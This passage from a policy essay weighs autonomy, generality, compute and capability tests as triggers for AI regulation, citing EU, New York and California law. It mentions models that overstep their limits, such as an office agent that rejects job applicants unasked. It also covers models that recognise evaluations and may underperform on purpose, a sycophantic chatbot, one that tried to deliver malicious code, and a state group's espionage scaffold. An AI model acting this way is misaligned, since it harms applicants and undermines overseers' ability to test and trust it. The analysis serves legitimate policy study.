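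The lighter treatment of level 2 assumes that the driver is a reliable safeguard. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla's marketing may have contributed to this gap. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the company had used misleading names for its driving features.

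More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, either. In Waymo's analyses, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. These are the company's own analyses, and they compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with level 2 systems. The cars have also had dangerous faults, and in December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after some had driven past stopped school buses. Still, this evidence makes it hard to defend a rule that assumes the least supervised cars are the most dangerous.

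Waymo's cars may be safe partly because regulators watched them closely. If so, that is a reason to watch level 2 systems more closely too.

### Employers who judge their own tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must every year get an independent audit for race and sex bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

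The city's rules defined "substantially assist" narrowly. The tool's score had to be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law would therefore apply to a firm that gave the applicant screener's score a weight of 40% and experience and qualifications 30% each, but not to one that weighted all three equally, even if its recruiters never read the applications with low scores.

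Employers decided for themselves whether they met this test. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might have been ignoring its duty, might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters had enough influence.

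The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Weak enforcement is part of the explanation, and a better definition wouldn't have fixed that. But the definition made enforcement harder, because only the employer can easily know how much a recruiter relied on a score.

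### The lender behind the score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. Even under the first two exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

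A company could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have advised that this doesn't work unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

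The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

This is a much better way than New York's to handle a human who decides in name only, although the two tests use similar words. The Court looked at what lenders did with the scores, while New York left that judgement to the employers. The ruling also applied to the company that knew how the score worked. The drawback is that the woman first had to lose the loan, complain to a regulator and go to court, and a credit agency may not know before it sells a score how heavily each customer will rely on it.

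### Systems that only advise

Some systems cause harm without acting themselves. From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which affected what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government abandoned the program in 2019.

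In that case, a regulator could at least argue that the clerks' role was nominal and treat the program as autonomous. This argument doesn't work for systems whose users actually decide. The version of GPT-4o that encouraged impulsive decisions only answered people who had written to it. A chemistry model that designs a toxic molecule is just as dangerous if a specialist has to make it. An autonomy trigger would put both systems in the lightest category.

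Approval may also add little safety when an agent does act. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve". A company might rate the second agent as safer in its safety tests because it fails without the click, but the risks are similar if users always click.

### Checking permissions instead of levels

A defender of autonomy as a trigger could replace levels of autonomy with facts that an inspector can check. A rule might apply to any agent that can, without approval, spend more than €1,000, delete records or contact people outside the firm. To find out whether the office agent is covered, the inspector could look at its settings and then ask it to spend €1,001.

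The inspector can use logs to check whether managers review requests before approving them. If a manager received 2,000 requests in a month, refused four and usually answered within two seconds, the manager was probably not reading them. A low refusal rate alone doesn't prove this, since the agent may rarely be wrong. The inspector could settle the question by planting some bad requests among the real ones, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If the manager approves nine out of ten of the bad requests, the approval step provides little protection.

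This approach has gaps. A firm could let its agent place ten orders of €999 to stay under a spending threshold. A short list of permissions can also understate what an agent can do, because an agent with open internet access can create accounts and contact strangers even if nobody listed those actions. Logs may also be scattered. Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one session, or see whether a person reviews the work afterwards. The customer is better placed to keep the full record, so the law would have to require the customer to keep it.

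### Autonomy on the five tests

| Test | A declared level of autonomy | Permissions and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track harm? | Partly, but it misses harmful advice and includes harmless monitoring | Better, if the rule picks permissions that matter, but it still misses advice |
| Can anyone observe it before harm occurs? | The design, yes, but not how people will use the system | Permissions, yes, but logs exist only after use begins |
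| Is it hard to evade? | No, because a company can add a nominal reviewer | Harder, especially with planted mistakes |
| Does it stay valid over time? | Often not, because users grant more freedom as they gain experience | Yes, if each new permission leads to a check |
| Does it point to someone able to act? | Not always, because the maker, the customer and the user all affect it | Usually, since somebody granted the permission |

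Autonomy is more useful than learning for deciding how strictly to oversee a system the law already covers, and Article 14(3) uses it this way. It is a poor test for which systems to cover, because by that measure the applicant screener and the Polish program would both look safer than a pool-cleaning robot.

A change of permissions can be a useful trigger for re-checking because it happens on a definite date. When the firm raised the office agent's spending limit from €100 to €5,000, it could have told the maker or repeated its own tests that day. But if the maker later swaps in a much stronger model, the permissions won't change, even though the agent can do far more with them.

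## Is generality a better trigger?

The office agent's maker rents its model from an AI company, which may also supply the model for a homework tutor, a legal search tool and several thousand other products. A law based on intended use has to deal with each product separately, although a fault in the model could affect them all. For example, if users can write prompts that make the model output personal data from its training material, the AI company can fix the fault once. If it doesn't, every company that builds on the model has to discover the problem and write its own filter.

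Gardhouse and colleagues make this argument about agents. They think changing the model stops it from leaking training data or producing prohibited content more reliably than asking every agent developer for overlapping safeguards. The model's maker also usually has more expertise and money. But it can't foresee every risk that arises once a customer adds tools and puts the agent to work, so this argument supports giving the maker only some of the duties.

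### "Significant generality" in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. This definition depends on what the model can do, so a company could not avoid it by advertising a general model as a tool for lawyers.

Makers of such models must document how they developed and tested them, tell the companies that build on the models what they can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open-source models can generally skip the documentation. Only makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", have heavier duties.

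Unlike the high-risk duties, these rules already apply. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Act doesn't specify how much generality is "significant". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of tasks as unworkable and use training compute instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

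For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²², just under it. These figures don't show which of the two can perform more tasks.

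The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and a model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it performs enough different tasks well. The maker of an unusual model still has to decide what counts as a wide range of tasks.

The rules can also apply to models that a company never sells. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. Her example is a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an internal OpenAI research model had the broadest confirmed role.

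No revised version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still dates them 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to July 2026 in one passage and April 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10²³ marker, so these dates are probably mistakes.

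### A third of the original training

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to what it changed. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

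10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about 33 times the compute that normally makes an entirely new model general-purpose. The table applies the threshold to the office agent, assuming that its model has 100 billion parameters and that the agent's maker, not the model's, makes the changes.

| Change | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of notes | 0 | 0% |
| Access to the firm's bank account | 0 | 0% |
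| Ten attempts at each task instead of one | 0 | 0% |
| One round of training on a billion tokens of company documents | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Retraining every night for a year on ten million tokens | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| Further training on six trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% |

Only training counts toward the threshold, so memory and tools add nothing. For the most powerful models, the Commission also counts related work such as generating training data, but not writing notes during use. The stored corrections that greatly improved Tablan and colleagues' bank agent would not count. Even if the authorities added every night's training together, the model that retrains nightly would need about 1,500 years to reach the threshold.

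The rule gives odd results when a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold then becomes a third of 10²³ operations. If the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that knows this has a threshold of 3 × 10²⁴, which is 90 times higher than the threshold for a company that can't find out or estimate the figure.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that under the guidelines, further training by the original maker never creates a new model. The maker has to keep its documentation up to date instead.

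In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explained why the threshold is lenient. Many European businesses only modify existing models, and the Commission did not want small modifications to subject them to the full set of duties. It expects that few modifiers currently qualify. Under the guidelines, a modification that uses little compute could still count if it changes the model enough, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure more like a fixed limit.

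Businesses seem to have responded accordingly. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that built chatbots on GPT-4 using its own prompts and document search. The company concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model. Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks build agents, reached the same conclusion after taking legal advice. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run such businesses, nevertheless warn that a compute test can miss changes that use little compute but have large effects.

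Both companies were probably right about the law. The result is partly sensible, because a company that adds a memory hasn't changed the model and would have little to add to the model's documentation. But if the finished agent is not high-risk either, its new abilities may not prompt anyone to check it again.

### Narrow models can be dangerous

Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model that only designs proteins. That is ten times the Commission's compute marker, but the model doesn't produce language or pictures and does only one kind of task. The Commission excludes a weather model with the same compute for these reasons, so it would exclude the protein model too, even if that model could help someone make a toxin more potent.

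The Act's extra duties for systemic risk would not apply, because they cover only general-purpose models. Annex III also does not list the design of proteins or chemicals among its high-risk uses. Laws on weapons would still apply to anyone who made the toxin, but the model's maker might have no duty under the AI Act to test for the danger.

A 2022 experiment shows that the worry is plausible. Researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model they normally used to design medicines and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, which would have been a separate and difficult step.

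The opposite error, covering a system that needs little oversight, does less harm. A small chatbot that is passable at recipes and grammar may count as general-purpose, as the Commission's 600-million-parameter example presumably would. Its maker would have to write some documents that few people need, but would not face the heavier duties for systemic risk.

### No agreed scale

Generality is also hard to measure directly. Suppose one model scores 60% on each of ten tasks, while another scores 95% on six and 20% on four. If the pass mark is 50%, the first model is competent at ten tasks and the second at six. If it is 80%, the ranking reverses, because the first is competent at none and the second still at six. The ranking also depends on whether translation into twenty languages counts as one task or twenty.

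In 2025 a group including Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio proposed scoring models on ten broad, equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reading and long-term memory. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new memories. Such a score is more informative than a count of operations, but the equal weights are a choice, and the group designed the scale to measure progress towards human-level AI, not to assign legal duties.

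The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model tuned by its developer for one task can still be significantly general, so specialisation doesn't settle the question either. That seems right for a chatbot tuned to answer legal questions, which can usually still write a poem. The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future. Until it does, compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it.

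### Work that nobody assigned

General models create a difficulty for Article 25(1)(c), the rule that a customer who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. Schnurr begins with an easy case, in which a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The chat system was not high-risk, and the company clearly made it so by turning it into a recruiting tool.

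In a harder case, a company gives a general assistant to all its staff, and people in HR start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. At a university, lecturers ask the same assistant for model answers, which they use when marking exams by hand. If such uses are enough to change the system's purpose, a great many ordinary customers will become providers of high-risk AI. Schnurr thinks this could defeat the Act's aim of keeping duties in proportion to risk.

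Finally, the assistant gains tools and the ability to plan. Suppose a manager tells it to clear a shared inbox that contains 80 job applications. It ranks the applicants, invites five to interview and rejects the rest, though nobody asked it to choose among them. Schnurr argues that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, because the rule presupposes that somebody decided to change the purpose.

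The firm could be responsible because it connected the agent to the inbox and gave it a vague instruction. But it is hard to call this a change of purpose if the firm did not know the agent would select candidates. The case is stronger if the manager finds out and lets it continue, since that is a decision. The firm would then have to complete a conformity assessment for the agent.

Alternatively, the agent's maker could have been responsible from the start. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It expects many providers to struggle to rebut this presumption because their own marketing mentions recruitment. On this reading, hiring was already part of the agent's purpose, so nobody needs to have changed that purpose.

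If the maker properly excluded hiring, and the firm never knew what the agent was doing, there may be no provider of a high-risk system. The firm could still be accountable to the rejected applicants under data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. The company that trained the underlying model would have its usual duties, but it could hardly have predicted in its documentation what was in the inbox.

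The maker is probably the best choice when it sold the agent as able to do anything, and the firm when it knowingly kept using the rankings. The first batch of rejections, sent before anyone noticed, remains unresolved. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to address purposes that emerge this way, including those that develop gradually through the daily work of a customer's staff.

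### Generality on the five tests

| Test | Placing duties on a model's maker | Deciding when to re-check a system |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track harm? | Partly, since a fault in a general model can spread widely, but it misses dangerous narrow models | Poorly, because a new tool can add risk without changing the model |
| Can anyone observe it before harm occurs? | Roughly, using compute and the type of output | Only if the change involves training |
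| Is it hard to evade? | Fairly, because marketing doesn't affect the test | No, because most modifications stay far below one third |
| Does it stay valid over time? | The concept does, but a fixed compute marker will age | No, because a system can change greatly while its model stays equally general |
| Does it point to someone able to act? | Yes, for faults in the model itself | Often not, if the agent took up the work by itself |

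The compute marker is easier to evade than the definition behind it. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model. Training a model with one billion parameters on ten trillion tokens this way would take 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the marker, however much the model learned from the larger one. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose, but someone would first have to test its capabilities.

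## Is capability a better trigger?

The main argument for a trigger based on capability is that an AI system can't cause severe harm without the ability to do so. An office agent can't hack into a bank unless its model is good enough at finding security flaws, no matter how freely it acts or how many notes it keeps. A capability trigger would cover the frozen chemistry model that designs toxic molecules, which triggers based on learning, autonomy or generality would all miss. It would not cover the phone keyboard or the pool-cleaning robot.

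A system's capability can't simply be looked up, so a legislature has to choose how to establish it. The law can require testing for dangerous abilities, which is slow and uncertain, or it can use a proxy, a figure that tends to rise with capability and is easier to obtain. The laws in force mostly use training compute. The European Commission also uses training compute to decide which models are general-purpose, but the thresholds for dangerous capability are at least a hundred times higher than the one for general-purpose models.

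### Compute thresholds in force

Article 51 of the AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the maker must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

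A rough calculation shows who can afford this much training. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2024, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions, and counts any later fine-tuning by the developer. Everyone who trains such a model must, for example, publish a report when they release it. Only developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

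New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute figure. Hochul and the legislature agreed to replace a test based on training cost with California's revenue test. Illinois passed its own frontier-model law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 and effective from January 2027.

A revenue test reduces the burden on small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no products for sale could train one of the world's most capable models and face only the lighter duties.

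The state laws also leave regulators dependent on what developers tell them. As Kwon and Casper pointed out in January 2026, California and New York required risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither law provided for independent verification.

### Several properties in one annex

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The criteria it should consider, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, training compute, and kinds of input and output. They also include the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

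The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations lets the Commission consider how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to learn new ones, its autonomy, and the tools it can access. Generality, learning and autonomy therefore all count as evidence of the model's capability.

In-context learning probably counts as adaptability under the annex, so a frozen model that can work out an unfamiliar card game from three examples in its prompt would qualify. The annex applies to models, not the products built on them, so six months of notes in the office agent's memory probably wouldn't count.

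The annex sets no overall threshold and does not rank its criteria. This lets the Commission designate an unusual model, but a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be designated, though it can easily work out whether its training compute will exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The leading developers rely on capability tests in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and improve AI itself. A model reaches the "high" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development.

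Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4 shows what such a test involves. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model scored 63%. Anthropic could not tell whether this result met its threshold, which was that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It released the model with its stricter safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the danger.

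That was a cautious decision, but Anthropic had written the threshold, run the test and interpreted the result. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided from the same figures that the help was not yet significant. A legal duty based on tests would need someone outside the company to make that judgement.

### What testers fail to draw out

A harder problem is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A failed test shows only that the testers could not make the model succeed with their prompts, tools and budget.

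Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. Testers who run it 100 times have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who can run it 500 times has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. This assumes the attempts are independent and failures don't alert the target, but an attacker working on a copy of the target's software can often arrange both.

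Attackers may also build better scaffolds than testers do. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025 and used it for espionage. They note that developers have started to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do at its limit. The new question is easier to answer, but it requires guessing who the attackers are. Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer can foresee everything customers will get its models to do. They suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and forums for new techniques, then re-test models already on the market.

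The tests are likely to be least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones regulators most want to measure. Some of the newer Anthropic models in the follow-up to the UK's cyber test recognised that they were being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better in the test, or perform worse on purpose.

### Small models that catch up

Training compute avoids these difficulties because a developer only has to count operations. Its weakness is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Three models illustrate this. The first two estimates use the formula from the previous section and leave out later rounds of training, while the third comes from the research group Epoch AI.

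| Model | Training operations | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the original GPT-4's training compute but scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (88.5% against 86.4%). Its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, outscored Gemini 3 on some benchmarks. It uses the same base model, and the extra training probably didn't bring its total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP.

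Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a good laptop. Goemans and colleagues report that a technique called recursive self-aggregation made it perform as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The model writes many answers to a problem, combines small groups of them into better answers, and repeats the process. Even if this took ten million tokens, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, a ten-millionth of the number used in training, and none of them would count towards a training threshold.

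Distillation has a similar effect. In January 2025 DeepSeek further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, most of them answers from its much larger R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. By the same formula, the open model's original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and 800,000 samples add very little to that. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but DeepSeek's almost certainly cost far less.

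More compute doesn't always mean a better model, either. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model, because OpenAI shifted its effort to the later stages of training.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models rise above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and they can't all have been among the most advanced. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, but raising it to exempt ordinary models would also exempt more of the dangerous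 models that need less compute.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that this matters little because the base model still limits what a scaffold or extra computation can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if that limit doesn't change, more people can reach a level of capability that is already dangerous. Which side is right depends on the harm a law is meant to prevent. The largest models are the ones to watch if the worry is an attack that nobody can carry out today, but a threshold on training compute will miss much of the danger if the worry is a known kind of attack becoming available to thousands of people.

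### Perplexity as a yardstick

A newer proposal would keep the convenience of a single number and tie it more closely to what a model has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The usual form is a logarithm, averaged over the *N* tokens of a test text:

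log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ *N*) × sum of log *p*(each token, given the text before it)

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their methods for understanding and monitoring AI have reached a definite milestone.

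Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a comment by Tenobrus that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had scored on a private set of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to agree on what should happen at the limit.

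Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total score of 1.2. The model that treats the word as one token averages 1.2 per token, while the model that splits it in two averages 0.6. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

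A more basic objection is that perplexity describes a model only after the first phase of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures in reply to OpenAI's.

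Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after the first phase of training, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. These appear to be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so perplexity would have missed about a year and a half of progress. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on the first phase would encourage developers to get more out of the second, which has its own alignment problems.

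### Harm that needs little capability

Neither tests nor proxies help with harm that requires little ability. Training a credit scorecard like those Poretschkin built from 150,000 borrowers' records would take perhaps a billion operations, if each record holds ten facts and the fitting procedure goes through them all a hundred times. The EU threshold is 10¹⁶ times higher, but a faulty scorecard can still lead lenders to refuse loans to thousands of people. Robodebt needed only division, and the applicant screener can rank people unfairly even if it can do nothing else.

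Small, narrow models can also be dangerous. The drug-design model that proposed nerve agents was far below all of these thresholds. A test for dangerous chemistry would have caught it, but nobody was required to run one. This model is the best example in favour of a capability trigger, yet the capability laws in force would not cover it.

Two equally able models may also behave very differently. In the simulated challenges after the UK incident, Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code, while its close successor Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Both would fall under the same rules if capability were the trigger. This is reasonable if the concern is what a criminal could do with a stolen copy, but a capability threshold is little help in predicting what either model will do when an ordinary customer gives it a hard task.

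### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. They claim only that an operation count identifies a few dozen models that deserve a closer look, not that it measures danger. The count is easy to make, and a developer knows it before training starts, when there are no abilities to test. An outsider can roughly check it against the number of chips a company has and how long they ran. A company that makes spelling checkers can see at once that the law doesn't apply to it. A law that required everyone to test for dangerous abilities would burden the makers of thousands of harmless products.

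This is a good defence of the EU's arrangement, in which the maker can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a smaller model, but a weaker one of a law with a fixed figure and no such power. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But a recommendation may take a year or two to become law, and the estimate from Epoch AI's researchers implies that the compute needed for a given ability will fall by roughly two thirds or more in that time.

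A first filter also has to be followed by an examination of the models it selects. If few regulators have the staff or the data to do this, the threshold in effect only determines which companies write reports.

### A waiting period for stronger models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much stricter regime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, and rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

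- Developers would assess risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, not only at release.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both their release and their training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
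- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. It is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development until nobody can follow it, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The concern has some support, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

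Most of the laws described so far apply to products on the market. Amodei's rule would instead apply to a model inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper explain that this matters because developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these versions run code on company servers or start training runs. The most capable version of a system may therefore be one that no customer sees. A federal bill from September 2025 would have provided no way to enforce its rules against such systems.

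The rule would depend heavily on what "significantly more capable" means. If it meant five points on a benchmark index, a company could build three models in a row, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would prevent this, as it does in the FDA's change plans.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment, during which it may still use the new model for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate, and it is much less than Amodei wants the law to require. However, a company that waits alone may fall behind. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei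 called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, makes a similar proposal. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the large companies that asked for them. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the approach fails for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses build. If the rules cover only companies near the frontier, as Parekh describes them, most of those models would be exempt and his objection largely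 wouldn't apply.

Sacks made a stronger point in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ operations is still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That seems plausible, since a training run of that size costs $14 million and the price is falling. A revenue test like California's would address much of his objection.

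*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his preferred alternative is product liability. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring an official to define capability. But it works only if the victims can show who caused the harm and the company can pay for it, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

Whatever the motives, a threshold high enough to spare start-ups also spares models like the first two in the table above, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei accepts that gap in his plan in order to concentrate on the companies with the most advanced models.

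### Capability on the five tests

| Test | Training compute | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|
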